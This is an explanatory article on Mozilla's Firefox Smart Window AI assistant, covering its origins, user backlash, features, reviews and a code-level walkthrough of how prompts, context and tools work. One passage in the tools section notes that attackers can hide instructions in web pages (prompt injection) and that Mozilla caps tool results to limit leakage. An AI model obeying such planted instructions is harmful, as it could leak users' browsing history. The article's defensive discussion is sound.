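# Firefox Smart Window and its use of Mistral's AI models

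## What is Firefox Smart Window, and why did Mozilla build it?

Smart Window is an optional type of window in Mozilla's Firefox browser with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant can summarize the page on the screen, compare open tabs, find a page the user visited last week and search the web for recent information. Smart Window is available only on desktop, and users have to sign in with a Mozilla account. Firefox still has its ordinary window, which Mozilla now calls the Classic Window, and the Private Window, which discards its browsing history when the user closes it. According to Mozilla's help page, *Get started with Smart Window*, users can have any mix of the three open at once, and switching a Classic Window to a Smart Window keeps its tabs in place.

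The product is still in beta, meaning that Mozilla offers it for public testing before it is finished. Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) described a gradual rollout in three countries as of 24 September, with a waitlist for everyone else. Rudra's *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI* (2026) reported that Mistral Small 4, from the French company Mistral, was added to the available models that same month. Changes since then have been small. Sneddon's *Firefox 160 release brings new floating 'mini window' mode* (2026) reported that Firefox 160, due on 10 November 2026, adds French support to the tab-organizing feature, and its list of changes does not include an end to the beta.

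### Mozilla, Firefox and Google's money

The Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox, describes itself as nonprofit-backed. Firefox matters more to the web than its size suggests because it runs on Mozilla's own engine, Gecko, one of the few independent browser engines left. A browser engine turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. Many competing browsers, including Microsoft's Edge, use the engine from Google's Chromium project.

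Firefox has a small share of the desktop browser market. eWeek's *Mozilla Unveils Opt-In ‘AI Window’ for Firefox Amid User Pushback* (2025) gave StatCounter's worldwide desktop figures for November 2025 as about 3.86% for Firefox and 78.23% for Google's Chrome. Those figures are a year old, but Chrome's share was then about twenty times Firefox's, and a year would hardly change that gap.

Google, Mozilla's biggest competitor, is also its main source of income. It pays to be Firefox's default search engine, and it covers most of Mozilla's bills, according to The Verge's interview with Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, reposted in techyes' *Mozilla ceo anthony enzor demeo*. In the same interview, excerpted in *New Mozilla CEO* (2025), Enzor-DeMeo said the company needs to diversify its revenue away from Google, though not away from the browser. The Verge understood his plan as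 a mix of subscriptions, advertising and perhaps a few deals to place search engines and AI services in Firefox.

AI is a second source of pressure on this arrangement, because someone who asks an assistant a question may never run the search that Google would have paid for. Mozilla does not give this as its reason for building Smart Window, but the risk seems relevant given the company's accounts.

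### How an assistant works, in outline

The assistant in Smart Window is a chat program that uses a language model to generate its answers. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It processes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Providers usually charge by the token.

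Training produces a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine those probabilities. A model is open-weight if its developer lets other people download the weights and run the model themselves. The developer may still keep the training data and code secret, so "open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source".

A model answers using only its training and its context, which is the material Firefox sends it. The context includes the user's question and may include the text of a page or notes about the user. It also includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions about how to behave, which the user does not write. If someone has four shops open in four tabs and asks which headphones to buy, the model can compare only the pages whose text is in its context. If it needs another page, it can produce a tool call, a request in a fixed format for the browser to do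 something, such as read a page or search the history. Firefox carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues its answer.

Tool calls can also turn an assistant into an agent that acts for the user, for example by finding a hotel, filling in the dates and booking the room. Mozilla classes Smart Window as an assistant, which answers questions and leaves the rest to the user. According to Mozilla's help page, it does not click buttons, fill in forms, buy or book anything, change browser settings or sign in to sites. It does act for the user in one small way, by grouping or closing tabs on request.

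That boundary is likely to move. Mozilla's *See what's next for Firefox*, a roadmap last updated on 7 October 2026, includes a feature in which the assistant fills in online forms and another in which it watches a web page and alerts the user to changes. The help page lists filling in forms among the things the assistant cannot do. Both features would have the software do work that the user would otherwise do by hand, though neither goes as far as booking a hotel.

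### From a chatbot sidebar to a separate window

Smart Window is easy to confuse with Firefox's older chatbot feature, a sidebar that displays an outside company's chat service next to the web page. Mozilla previewed the sidebar in late 2024 and shipped it in Firefox 135 in February 2025, according to Thurrott's *Mozilla Announces AI Window for Firefox*. By September 2026, the choices were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral's own chatbot, Le Chat. The help page for Smart Window also mentions Microsoft's Copilot.

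The sidebar mainly saves the user from switching tabs. A chatbot there cannot see the open tabs or the browsing history, so it works with whatever the user gives it. Smart Window's assistant is Mozilla's own and is connected to the browser. It automatically uses the current page as context, can read other tabs the user points to, and can search the history. Firefox users can use Mistral's technology in both places. Le Chat in the sidebar is a complete service that Mistral runs, while in Smart Window a Mistral model generates the text for Mozilla's assistant.

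Mozilla announced Smart Window in November 2025 under the name AI Window. It wasn't available yet, but people could join a waitlist. The announcement, *Introducing AI, the Firefox way*, gave two reasons for building it. First, more and more people reach the web through AI, and Mozilla thought an independent browser should help decide how that works. Second, Mozilla argued that browsers from AI companies force people to use AI all the time or not at all, and tend to keep them talking to a chatbot when they could be browsing the web.

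Adam Fishman, a Mozilla vice president of product, made the first argument more combatively in an interview for Techlore's *Is Firefox AI Private?*, saying that in 25 years Mozilla had never sat on the sidelines. This is a somewhat persuasive reason to take part in AI, but it does not show that taking part requires an assistant inside the browser. Fishman's best example in the interview was a small model that runs on the user's own device, writes descriptions of images for blind people, and needs no chat window.

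The second argument does lead to this particular design, because a person who never opens a separate AI window can go on browsing as before. Thurrott's *Mozilla Evolves Smart Window in Firefox Ahead of General Release* reports that the feature was renamed from AI Window to Smart Window. It also says that in March 2026 Mozilla's head of Firefox compared it to the Private Window and called it a "one-way door to AI". Thurrott took this to mean that people could use AI without giving it their browser context. That reading fits people who don't use Smart Window, but it is wrong for those who do, because Smart Window adds exactly that context.

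In December 2025 the project became part of a larger plan. Enzor-DeMeo, the general manager of Firefox, became Mozilla's chief executive on the 16th. In his first post in the role, he wrote that Firefox would become "a modern AI browser" and the center of a wider family of software. He promised that AI would always be a choice that people could easily turn off. He also set a "double bottom line", which required Mozilla's work to serve its mission and succeed in the market. Over three years, that meant investing in AI and finding revenue beyond search. In a press release on the 16th, Mozilla spoke of returning Firefox to growth.

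Enzor-DeMeo told The Verge that Mozilla would not be training a giant model of its own soon. It would offer several models instead, some open-source, some hosted by Mozilla and some from the big companies. "We're not incentivized to push one model or the other," he said. That was a fair description, since Mozilla had no model to sell. It would be less fair if Mozilla made the AI placement deals mentioned in the same interview, because companies that pay for placement in a browser generally expect it to be prominent.

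### The backlash

Many Firefox users hated the idea. *Building AI the Firefox way*, by Mozilla product manager Jolie, invited comments on AI Window in Mozilla's public forum. The thread grew to 983 replies, and page after page of them asked the company to stop. The post had already conceded that many people would prefer no AI in their browser and promised more settings to control it. Several people took the word "soon" in that promise as proof that Mozilla had its priorities backwards, since they thought the off switch should have come first.

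Many replies amount to "no one wants this", which the thread cannot establish. People who are content with a plan, or have never heard of it, seldom join a forum to discuss it, and at least one objector had created an account just to object. The number of replies is good evidence that a committed group was angry, but poor evidence of what most Firefox users think.

The most common objection was that AI is bloat, and that Mozilla should spend its limited effort on a fast browser that does not crash. Another was distrust. One commenter wrote that what is optional today will be part of the basic features tomorrow and impossible to remove. Enzor-DeMeo did not ease this distrust when he told The Verge that blocking ad blockers in Firefox could bring in another $150 million. He added that he did not want to do it, but a blogger quoted in *New Mozilla CEO* took the remark as a hint that Mozilla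 had considered the idea.

A commenter named DFNPLP objected on security grounds, arguing that AI features would probably have some control over the browser, so a flaw in them could expose the user's accounts. Attackers could target the code even on the computers of people who had switched it off. DFNPLP wanted Mozilla to supply AI as a separate extension that people could choose to install. Others objected on principle. The most thorough of them, mcc, did not want the code on the computer at all, did not want to support any organization that sells or uses AI products, and wanted to keep people with AI browsers off mcc's own websites.

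### What the block switch settles

Mozilla kept Smart Window but added a way to block it. Firefox's settings now have a page named AI controls. Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* explained on 2 September 2026 that a single switch there blocks the browser's current and future AI features, along with the pop-ups that promote them. Users can also set features individually, including translation, tab group suggestions, link previews and the chatbot sidebar. Smart Window is on the same page. Windows Report's *Early first look* noted that many users regard the controls as a kill switch. Fishman said that turning everything off also deletes the AI models that Firefox has stored on the computer.

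This is a real concession. In December 2025, a critic quoted in *New Mozilla CEO* asked how easy "easily" would be, and a reader's comment on the same post listed eleven hidden settings that users had to change to disable Firefox's AI. One switch now replaces that list and also addresses the complaint about constant prompting. Mozilla's promise about future features will hold only if the company puts each new one under the switch.

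Smart Window is opt-in in the sense that the assistant does nothing until a person opens the window, signs in and completes the setup. But where the product is available, people who don't want to see its entry points have to find the switch and use it to block them. Some of the forum's critics had asked for no AI features to appear on the screen until the user looked for them.

DFNPLP's objection also still applies. The switch deletes stored models, but Firefox still ships with the code for Smart Window. The danger is smaller than with a running feature, because attackers must first find a way to reach code that is not in use, and an assistant that cannot click or sign in gives them less to steal than the one DFNPLP feared. Some danger remains, though, and an extension would have avoided it. No setting can recover the development time either, or satisfy people who want nothing to do with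 an organization that uses AI. Mozilla clearly does, since Fishman told Techlore that Anthropic's model Claude Opus had found 22 security flaws in Firefox's code in two weeks.

The only option left for those users is to switch browsers. Several people in the thread recommended LibreWolf, a version of Firefox that other developers maintain without the AI. It is built from Mozilla's code, so people who switch to it still depend on Mozilla staying in business.

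That makes one commercial objection in the thread more serious than the insults around it. KelsonV compared Mozilla to the producers of an aging television series who change the show to attract new viewers, lose the old ones and gain nobody. The argument is that most people who choose Firefox do not want this kind of AI, and that people who do want it will not come to Firefox for it. Mozilla is betting that some of them will. StatCounter's 3.86% figure is too early to test either view, because it dates from the month of the announcement, before the public could try the window.

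## What can a user do with Smart Window, and how well does it work?

A user can open a new Smart Window or convert the current window from Firefox's main menu. The first time, Firefox runs a short setup, which It's FOSS's *I Tried Firefox Smart Window, and It Won Me Over a Little* describes step by step. The reviewer, who tested Firefox 151.0.2 on Ubuntu Linux in May 2026, signed in with a Mozilla account, accepted updated terms of use and a separate privacy policy, picked a model, and chose what the assistant could learn from.

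Firefox should have made it clearer which company's model users were choosing. It offered three options called Fast, Flexible and Personal, which ran on models from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. The reviewer picked Personal, noticed too late that it used OpenAI's model, and had to change it in the settings. OMG! Ubuntu, which tried a beta of Firefox 149 on a Mac in March, found that the setup screen did not show the models' names. Both reviews came out before Mozilla added Mistral Small 4 in September.

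In May, the last step of setup had two boxes already ticked, one to let the assistant learn from chats in Smart Window and one to let it learn from browsing activity across Firefox. This learning is optional, as Mozilla states on its help page, but someone who clicked through setup quickly would have agreed to let the assistant learn from ordinary browsing in the Classic Window too.

After setup, users can switch a window between Smart and Classic from the title bar. Since Firefox 151.0.2, they can make Smart Window the default, so it opens whenever Firefox starts or another program opens a link.

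### One box for questions, searches and addresses

A new tab in a Smart Window replaces the address bar with a single box that takes questions for the assistant, web searches and site addresses. In the build that OMG! Ubuntu tested, this box also replaced the usual search bar and the feed of recommended stories, and buttons under it suggested things to do. Firefox sometimes asks the user whether to run a search or put the question to the model, as it did when the It's FOSS reviewer wanted a summary of an article.

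The box changes a part of the browser that people use all day, and some testers disliked that. On Mozilla's public forum, a user named septaphon reported a slight lag after opening a new tab from the keyboard, which made the box miss the first letter when someone typed fast. Another user pointed out that keyword shortcuts did not work in the box. Firefox lets people assign a short word to a bookmark or search engine, and has built-in shortcuts such as @history, which searches only pages already visited. These shortcuts still worked in the ordinary address bar.

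Septaphon wanted the normal new tab, with the AI as a second option. For someone who mostly types addresses and simple searches, losing a letter many times a day could easily waste more time than the assistant saves.

In other reports on Mozilla's forum, one user lost the main menu button, which Mozilla tells people to click to open a Smart Window, and another received two invitations to the beta but landed on the waitlist page each time. The waitlist fault should matter less now, because Mozilla began opening Smart Window to everyone in the United States, Canada and France with Firefox 155 on 1 September, according to its *155.0 Firefox Release* (2026). These are single reports from a beta, so we can't tell from them how common each fault was.

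### Reading and comparing pages

On an ordinary web page, the assistant appears in a sidebar that the user opens and closes with an Ask button. In March, the sidebar reopened whenever the OMG! Ubuntu reviewer returned to a tab, and the reviewer could not tell whether this was a bug or intentional. By September, Smart Window had a setting to keep the sidebar closed.

A user can add pages besides the one on the screen by typing @ or clicking a plus button and picking from a list of recent tabs. The help page suggests asking for a two-sentence summary, a list of every person the page mentions, or a five-question quiz on it. With a recipe open, a user can ask the assistant to halve the quantities or find a substitute for an ingredient.

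For shopping, the suggested prompt is to name two tabs and ask for a recommendation based on criteria such as price or ratings. Stating the criteria helps because the recommendation may otherwise be based on things that don't matter to the buyer.

The help page is inconsistent about which tabs the assistant can see. Its list of what Smart Window can access includes only the current page, tabs the user adds by hand, and history the user asks about. But one of its sample prompts is "Compare the headphones I have open", with no tabs added, and an FAQ answer says the assistant can see recent and open tabs. Users would be safer assuming that the assistant can at least find out which tabs are open.

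Smart Window summarized well in the one test that looked closely at summarizing. The It's FOSS reviewer had by then switched to Flexible, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen model, and asked about an article the reviewer had written on a dispute over Bambu Lab's software license. The summary was detailed, and the reviewer, who as the article's writer was a good judge of it, spotted no major problems. But the test covered only one article, and summarizing a single page is about the easiest task for an assistant like this, because everything the model needs is already in its context.

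Comparing tabs is harder because two shops may describe the same feature in different words, or one may leave it out, in which case the model has to identify the missing information without guessing at it. Mozilla has advertised comparison since it first announced the product, but neither reviewer reported trying it.

### Finding things again

Smart Window began mainly as a place to chat. Mozilla's *Smart Window*, which announced a set of new features, explained that testers had come to use the product for everyday browsing, including searching and getting to sites, and that this had shaped the update. SiliconANGLE's *Firefox updates Smart Window, a new in-browser AI assistant* (2026) dates the update to 18 August. Most of the update was about helping users resume unfinished work.

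The assistant could already search the browsing history from a description. One of Mozilla's examples is a request for all the Denver hotel links the user viewed last week. This helps when someone remembers only a page's subject and roughly when they saw it, whereas an ordinary history search works best with a word from the title or address. The August update added page thumbnails, so users can pick the right page from similar results without opening them all. The search covers Classic and Smart Windows but never Private ones.

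Mozilla quoted one tester who kept track of a "train of thought" with Smart Window, and mentioned another who found something without remembering where it had been. Companies choose flattering stories like these, and no independent reviewer has reported testing the history search. Still, it seems to be the function with the best reason to be built into the browser, since an outside chatbot has no browsing history to search.

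Firefox also saves the chats. A separate page lists them by date, with links to the pages that prompted them, and the user can delete any chat. In September, Firefox 155 added suggested prompts for returning to an earlier topic.

### Searching the web

Web search changed more in 2026 than any of the older functions. In the March build, most specific questions triggered a Google search in the tab. The assistant moved to the sidebar, read the top results and wrote an answer from them. If it needed more information, it ran another search using its own terms.

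OMG! Ubuntu's reviewer tested this with questions about OMG! Ubuntu itself, a site the reviewer had been writing since 2009. The answers, from a model the review does not name, largely rephrased what was already on Google's results page and added confident-sounding inferences that often had little substance. This may be partly because the results the assistant read included Google's own AI overview. The model was therefore sometimes summarizing another model's summary, which the user could already read on the same screen, and it could repeat any mistakes in it.

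The It's FOSS reviewer had a better experience two months later. A search for what food goes best with shawarma "went fine". In a follow-up, the reviewer asked whether the suggestions in Google's overview came from authentic culinary traditions or from misappropriation, and was surprised that the assistant engaged with the question properly. The review does not mention checking whether the answer was true.

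In August, Mozilla added a second way to search, through a company called Exa. The assistant now retrieves current information and shows its sources in the chat, without opening a results page. It searches this way automatically when a question concerns recent events, needs a specific fact, or goes beyond the user's tabs, history and memories.

According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, if the assistant cannot answer well or determines that the user wanted a search, it may use memories, open pages or earlier chat to rewrite the query before it goes to the search provider. The search can therefore include details that the user never typed.

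In its notes for Firefox 155, Mozilla claims that answers with Exa sources now arrive in roughly a fifth of the time, and calls them accurate and trustworthy. The notes include no accuracy figures and no explanation of how Mozilla measured the speed. The visible sources are still an improvement on what OMG! Ubuntu found in March, because users can open them to check an answer. Checking takes some effort, though, and a link alone doesn't show whether the model read the source correctly.

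### Tidying tabs

A user can ask the assistant to group tabs about travel, group tabs similar to the current one, or close tabs on a particular subject. The assistant names each new group after its contents unless the user supplies a name. Since August, Smart Window has also suggested groups without a typed request, and it can find duplicate tabs for the user to close with a click. These suggestions appeared earlier in Mozilla's beta of Firefox 154. Firefox 155 improved the selection of tabs for groups and gave the groups clearer names.

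Grouping mistakes are easy to fix, since the user can see them at once and drag a tab elsewhere. Closing tabs is riskier, because someone who asks the assistant to close every tab about travel may have forgotten that one of them contains a half-written booking form.

### Memories, as the user meets them

If the user allows it, Smart Window keeps "memories", short notes about the user that help personalize answers. The help page suggests asking for new recipes or a morning routine, where these notes should be useful.

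The controls over memories are fairly good. When a prompt includes memories, the chat shows which ones, and the user can rerun the prompt without them to see what difference they made. A settings page lists every memory, with buttons to delete one or all of them. The user can also turn off learning from chats, browsing or both.

A user can turn memories off for a single chat in the box where they type, but Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window* warns that this only stops the assistant from using memories in that chat. Firefox may still create new ones from the conversation. Someone who turns memories off before asking about an illness probably expects Firefox not to save anything about it, and would have to check the settings afterwards to see whether it had.

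OMG! Ubuntu found a worse problem in March. Smart Window's list of memories included searches and site visits from months before the reviewer set it up. Firefox had used this history without warning, which the reviewer called the creepiest part of the product. Mozilla admitted the mistake and said it would limit memories to activity after a person opts in.

It is unclear whether this limit took effect. According to Mozilla's September help page, memories can come from chats and from "anything stored in your browser history", and the page doesn't mention when the user opted in. Elsewhere, it refers to recent browsing activity. The wording may just be imprecise, but a new user would do well to review the list of memories soon after setup. Neither reviewer reported that memories had improved an answer, so the evidence that they help is still mostly Mozilla's own claims.

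### Form filling and page alerts

Mozilla's October roadmap put a "Try now" link beside both page alerts and form filling, which the September help page had ruled out. The links lead to the general page for turning on Smart Window, so they are weak evidence that either feature had shipped.

Mozilla announced form autofill and website monitoring on 27 October, according to Mendes (2026) in *Firefox’s Smart Window gets form autofill and website monitoring*. Firefox 159 came out the same day, according to MDN's *Firefox 159 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026), and K (2026), in *Firefox v159 adds passwords to the sidebar, brings tab search shortcut*, listed page watching among its new features. A day later, Europa Press' *Smart Window de Firefox ahora monitoriza cambios en páginas web* (2026) reported that both features were available in the beta, in English, in the United States and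 Canada. Other markets were to follow in the coming months, so users in France did not get them at launch.

To fill in a form, the user chooses which open tabs the assistant may use. The assistant finds the blank fields, looks for matching information in those tabs and suggests what to enter. For example, someone claiming travel expenses could share the tab with the hotel receipt instead of copying out the dates and total. Mozilla says it does not keep the data this generates.

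The user still has to check the result, because a form with every field filled looks finished even if an entry is wrong. A wrong date on an official form can mean starting again, though the same mistake in a summary may do no harm.

Page alerts suit things that change at unpredictable times, such as shop prices or listings on a job site. A user can run up to 15 of these tasks at once, each covering up to five pages. If nothing changes, a task stops after 90 days. Alerts arrive as Firefox notifications, so they work only for people who have notifications turned on.

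The help page also rules out acting "independently in any way". That is now out of date too, at least in a narrow sense, because software that keeps checking a page for weeks after a single request is acting independently, even if it only reads.

A user's choice of chat model may not apply to these features. According to Europa Press, form filling uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and page monitoring uses Qwen. A user in the United States who picks Mistral Small 4 for chat will apparently still get a Google model when filling in a form.

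A third feature on the roadmap, Pick Up Where You Left Off, brings together related tabs and recently visited pages when the user returns to a task. Mozilla described it in August as coming soon. The conversation prompts in Firefox 155 do something similar for chats, but the main evidence that the feature is available for tabs and pages is another "Try now" link to the same general page.

Smart Window seems to have changed little since October. Mozilla's *Firefox Beta and Developer Edition Release Notes* (2026) list no new functions for it in the Firefox 161 beta of 9 November. Mozilla's *161.0.1 Firefox Release* (2026) shows that by 2 December Firefox 161 had reached the public and received its first fixes, including one for failed updates on Macs.

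### The limits

Smart Window works only on desktop and laptop computers, and users must be at least 18. Chats and memories do not sync between devices, so a user who starts a conversation on one computer cannot continue it on another. Other people who use the same computer may be able to read a user's chats and memories.

Smart Window also limits how much a user can chat each day. A user who reaches the limit can keep browsing in Smart Window but cannot chat until midnight Eastern Time, usually 6 a.m. in France. The help page does not give the number of messages allowed, so heavy users cannot plan around the limit.

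Some functions run small models on the user's machine and need at least 4 GB of available memory, which an older laptop with many tabs open may not have. Without it, Smart Window still opens, but it does not use memories to personalize answers, and its history search may be worse.

The assistant cannot access passwords, payment details or files on the device. Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of Use* allow the company to discontinue the product at any time, as long as it notifies users.

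### How often is it right?

It's FOSS judged Smart Window good enough for daily use, though its reviewer prefers to keep AI out of Firefox on most days. OMG! Ubuntu's reviewer did not want AI as the main way to browse and would not use Smart Window.

The reviewers disagreed partly because of taste, but they also tested different things. One mainly praised a summary of a single page, while the other mainly criticized answers the assistant put together from search results. Both could be right, because a model that summarizes a page well may still give poor answers from search results.

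Smart Window was also changing quickly. In March, OMG! Ubuntu could not get it to work on Linux, but by May, It's FOSS was running it on Ubuntu without trouble. The web search that disappointed in March now uses Exa and shows its sources. The models have changed too, so both criticism and praise from the spring may be out of date.

OMG! Ubuntu's reviewer also asked each of the three models where it was running. Google's model did not give a location, Qwen named Alibaba's cloud, and OpenAI's model named OpenAI's servers. The reviewer wondered whether to trust these replies but found them plausible, given what Mozilla can afford. The replies are weak evidence, because a model cannot determine where it is running unless something in its context states it, and its maker's servers are the obvious guess. A user who asks Smart Window about itself may get a fluent but unfounded answer.

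Neither review measures accuracy or claims to. A proper test would use Smart Window to ask each model a fixed set of questions with known answers, score the replies, and repeat this after major updates. It would need to cover history search and tab comparison, where the browser has to find the right material before the model can use it. News coverage of Smart Window does not seem to mention any outside test of this kind. Rudra's September news report on the arrival of Mistral Small 4 did not include one either.

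According to Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private*, Mozilla tests the models for safety by giving them prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and counting how often they refuse. These tests don't measure accuracy, so a model that refuses every dangerous request could still get the price of a hotel wrong. On medical, legal and financial questions, the assistant adds a disclaimer encouraging the user to consult a professional. The topic triggers the disclaimer, so it appears whether or not the answer is correct.

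## What happens between a question and its answer?

Firefox's public source code shows what Smart Window does with a question. In outline, Firefox checks the user's account, picks a set of instructions for the model, adds some context and sends everything to a server. The model then returns either an answer or a request for something from the browser, such as the text of a page. If it returns a request, Firefox sends back the result and waits for the next reply.

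This section follows an example question: "Which of the Denver hotels I looked at last week has parking?" The hotels and their pages are fictional, but the steps follow Mozilla's code from spring 2026. The system prompt is version 2.19 of the one Mozilla wrote for Alibaba's Qwen model, last modified on 20 March 2026. Mistral Small 4 arrived six months later, so its prompt may differ. Mozilla has also changed several steps since the spring, especially web search.

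### Choosing the instructions

Because a single box takes questions, searches and addresses, Firefox first guesses which one the user is typing. Mozilla's code doesn't classify text as a possible chat until it is at least three characters long, and it waits briefly between keystrokes to avoid reassessing the text at every letter.

When the user sends the question, Firefox requests a credential from their Mozilla account. If it gets none, it stops and shows a sign-in prompt. Otherwise it attaches the credential to every call it makes to the model.

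Firefox then gets a system prompt from Remote Settings, Mozilla's service for changing the browser's configuration without releasing a new version. According to Mozilla's *AI Window Prompts*, each record in the relevant collection is for a specific feature and model. Chat, naming a saved chat and each step in creating memories all have their own records. A record holds the prompt, its version number, settings for the model and a list of other prompts to load with it.

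Mozilla's selection code starts by discarding records that this version of Firefox cannot use. For chat, it keeps only those whose version number starts with 2. Among these, it looks for the model named in the user's settings, then for the option the user picked during setup, and finally for the default. In March the default was Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. It's FOSS found that the "Flexible" option used the same model in May. If no record fits, Firefox uses a prompt stored in the browser.

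This arrangement lets Mozilla correct a bad instruction without waiting for the next release. It also means the assistant's behavior can change without a browser update, so two reviewers with the same version of Firefox may have tested different prompts.

The user's choice of model applies only to chat. For every other feature, the spring code uses the default record unless the user has connected a custom model. That would explain why form filling and page alerts, which Mozilla added in October, reportedly run on fixed models.

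The record also sets the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token. At 1.0, the setting for Qwen, the model uses its computed probabilities unchanged. A lower value would favor the most likely tokens more. Because the choice is partly random, two people who ask the same question can get different answers, or even different tool calls.

### What goes into the context

Along with the system prompt and the question, Firefox can add four things to the context: the date, the current tab, any pages the user mentioned with @, and relevant memories.

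The model needs the date because it has no clock. The prompt gives Qwen's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, and without a date the model could not work out what "last week" means. If the user asks about the hotels on Wednesday 25 March 2026, the model can work out that last week ran from Monday 16 March to Sunday 22 March. The user has not used @ to mention any pages, but Firefox might add a memory that this person usually travels by car.

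The browser's code originally contained the text that introduces this live information. Mozilla later moved that text to Remote Settings so that developers could word it differently for each model. More recent code also keeps the user's approximate location, worked out from their IP address and reduced to city, region and country. That should help with questions about nearby hotels, which a model could not otherwise answer without asking where the user is.

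The model retains nothing between calls, so Firefox resends the whole conversation each time. A chat that draws on several long web pages soon becomes slow to process, so Firefox removes duplicate copies of a page before sending. Mozilla's developers also plan to shorten old page text and long old questions and, as a last resort, drop the oldest parts of the chat. The assistant might then no longer have the beginning of a very long conversation.

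### The trip to the model

Firefox hands the request to a separate part of the browser called the inference process. According to Mozilla's *Architecture*, this process can run several kinds of model on the user's computer, but for chat it sends the request to a server. Normally that server is the Mozilla proxy, which forwards the request to the company running the model. The code calls this route "openai" because it uses a message format that OpenAI introduced and many other companies adopted, not because the request necessarily goes to OpenAI.

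An error message in Mozilla's *ai window get_open_tabs bug*, a bug report from early 2026, shows that one request for Alibaba's model, Qwen, went to Google's cloud service Vertex AI. It passed through LiteLLM, a program that translates between providers' formats. At least some Qwen requests were therefore running on Google's servers. When OMG! Ubuntu's reviewer asked Qwen in March where it was running, its answer was Alibaba's cloud, which was probably wrong.

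The answer comes back in small pieces, which Firefox displays as they arrive. That is why text seems to type itself into the chat.

### The tools

Firefox runs the model's tool calls on the user's computer. It adds each result to the conversation and calls the model again, until a reply contains no tool calls. If a reply contains several tool calls, the spring code runs only the first.

Mozilla's spring code defines four main tools, plus a fifth that lists the user's memories.

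| Tool | What the model supplies | What Firefox returns |
|---|---|---|
| `get_open_tabs` | Nothing | Titles and addresses of up to 15 tabs, most recently viewed first |
| `search_browsing_history` | A search phrase, a start time and an end time, all optional | Up to 15 pages from the browsing history |
| `get_page_content` | One or more page addresses | About 10,000 characters of text from each page |
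| `run_search` | Nothing for the first message in a chat, a search query after that | Up to 15,000 characters from a page of search results |
| `get_user_memories` | Nothing | Every saved memory |

The first tool lets the assistant list open tabs that the user never pointed to, though only those in Smart Windows. Mozilla's help page is inconsistent about this. The list contains titles and addresses but no page text. If the user asks the assistant to compare headphones across their open tabs, the model has to find the right tabs first and then request their contents. The model receives only the 15 most recently viewed tabs, so the comparison may be incomplete if the user has more open.

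Mozilla kept these limits low on purpose. Attackers can hide instructions to the model in a web page, which is called prompt injection. A limit of 15 results reduces how much of the user's history a manipulated model could leak.

The history search compares meanings as well as words. Firefox converts the search phrase and each page's title and description into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the meanings are similar. A search for "places to stay" can find a page titled "Denver Hotels". Matching by meaning works less well for broad categories such as games, movies and news, so Mozilla's developers added a temporary rule that gives extra weight to certain sites.

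The system prompt contains rules for choosing among the tools. The model should normally search the user's history when a question includes a phrase like "yesterday" or "last week". It should use `get_open_tabs` for questions about what is open now, and `get_page_content`, never a web search, for questions about the current page. If the user is already looking at search results on the same subject, the model should read those before running another search. It should answer general questions, such as how photosynthesis works, without any tool.

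Some subjects always require a web search, even if the model appears able to answer without one. They include weather, sports scores, prices, opening hours, current officeholders, and medical and legal questions. These rules can conflict. For example, "Which hotel I looked at last week is cheapest?" involves both the user's history and current prices, and the prompt leaves the choice of the most relevant tool to the model.

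### The hotel question, call by call

For the question about parking, the rules direct the model to the browsing history. The model's first reply is a call to `search_browsing_history` with the phrase "Denver hotels" and a time range of 16 through 22 March. Firefox runs the search and returns the titles and URLs of three pages, for the Hotel Alder, the Hotel Birch and the Hotel Cedar. None of the titles mentions parking.

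In its second reply, the model calls `get_page_content` with all three addresses. The Alder's page is still open in a Smart Window, so Firefox takes the text from that tab. It loads the other two pages without showing them. The Alder's text describes a parking garage, the Birch's text does not mention parking, and the Cedar's page returns no text.

The third reply is the answer. A good one would state that the Alder has a garage and link to its page. It would also state that the Birch's page does not mention parking and that the Cedar's page could not be read. A worse one would state that only the Alder has parking, which does not follow from what the model received. The prompt instructs the model to use only what the tools returned, but nothing in the spring code checks whether it does.

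Other things could go wrong before that point. If the user had compared hotels on a booking site, the history might contain only a general page of Denver listings, which could show different hotels when loaded again. The same problem affects any page that is no longer open, because Firefox reads the current version, which may have changed since last week. Details about parking may also come after the first 10,000 characters.

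Models differ in how well they use these tools. In February 2026, a tester using an early build of Firefox 149 filed a bug report with Mozilla about Google's model, titled *Gemini has Difficulties retrieving pages from History*. This is only one report on an unfinished build, but the hotel answer depends on retrieving pages from history.

### From reply to screen

The model has to link, in the text, to the source of any fact it takes from a tool. Each link should have a label of two to five words and the source's exact address. Once the answer is complete, the spring code compares the links with a list of addresses from the user's tabs, @ mentions and history results. If a link isn't on the list, Firefox writes a warning to a technical log, but the user still sees the link. The code doesn't check whether the linked page supports the claim.

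Mozilla has since made invented links less likely. Models reproduce full addresses unreliably, according to a comment in Mozilla's search code. In newer code, Firefox gives the model a short label for each address and replaces the label with the real address when it displays the answer, though the model can still pick the wrong label.

The model can also suggest up to two follow-up messages, which Firefox turns into buttons. Mozilla wants these under eight words and worded as if the user had written them. The model must be able to answer them without another search, so "Find cheaper hotels" would break the rules.

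Firefox saves the chat in a database on the user's computer. It can title the chat with the first four words of the message, which here would be "Which of the Denver", or use a separate prompt to have a model write a more useful title.

### How web search changed

Suppose the user now asks, "How much is parking there this weekend?" Prices always require a search, and the spring code and the current version differ most at this step.

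In the spring, `run_search` waited up to 15 seconds for the results page to load in the tab and another two for it to settle, then sent the page's text to the model. For this follow-up, the model would have written its own query, probably adding the hotel's name.

For the first message in a chat, though, Firefox sent the search engine exactly what the user had typed. If the model had wrongly chosen `run_search` for the original question, Firefox would have sent "Which of the Denver hotels I looked at last week has parking?" without the names of the hotels.

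The spring code allowed only one search per message. If the model tried to search again, Firefox returned an error instructing it to answer with what it had and ask whether to continue. After three blocked attempts, Firefox removed the search tool, which forced the model to write an answer. Mozilla added this limit because models sometimes got stuck requesting searches repeatedly.

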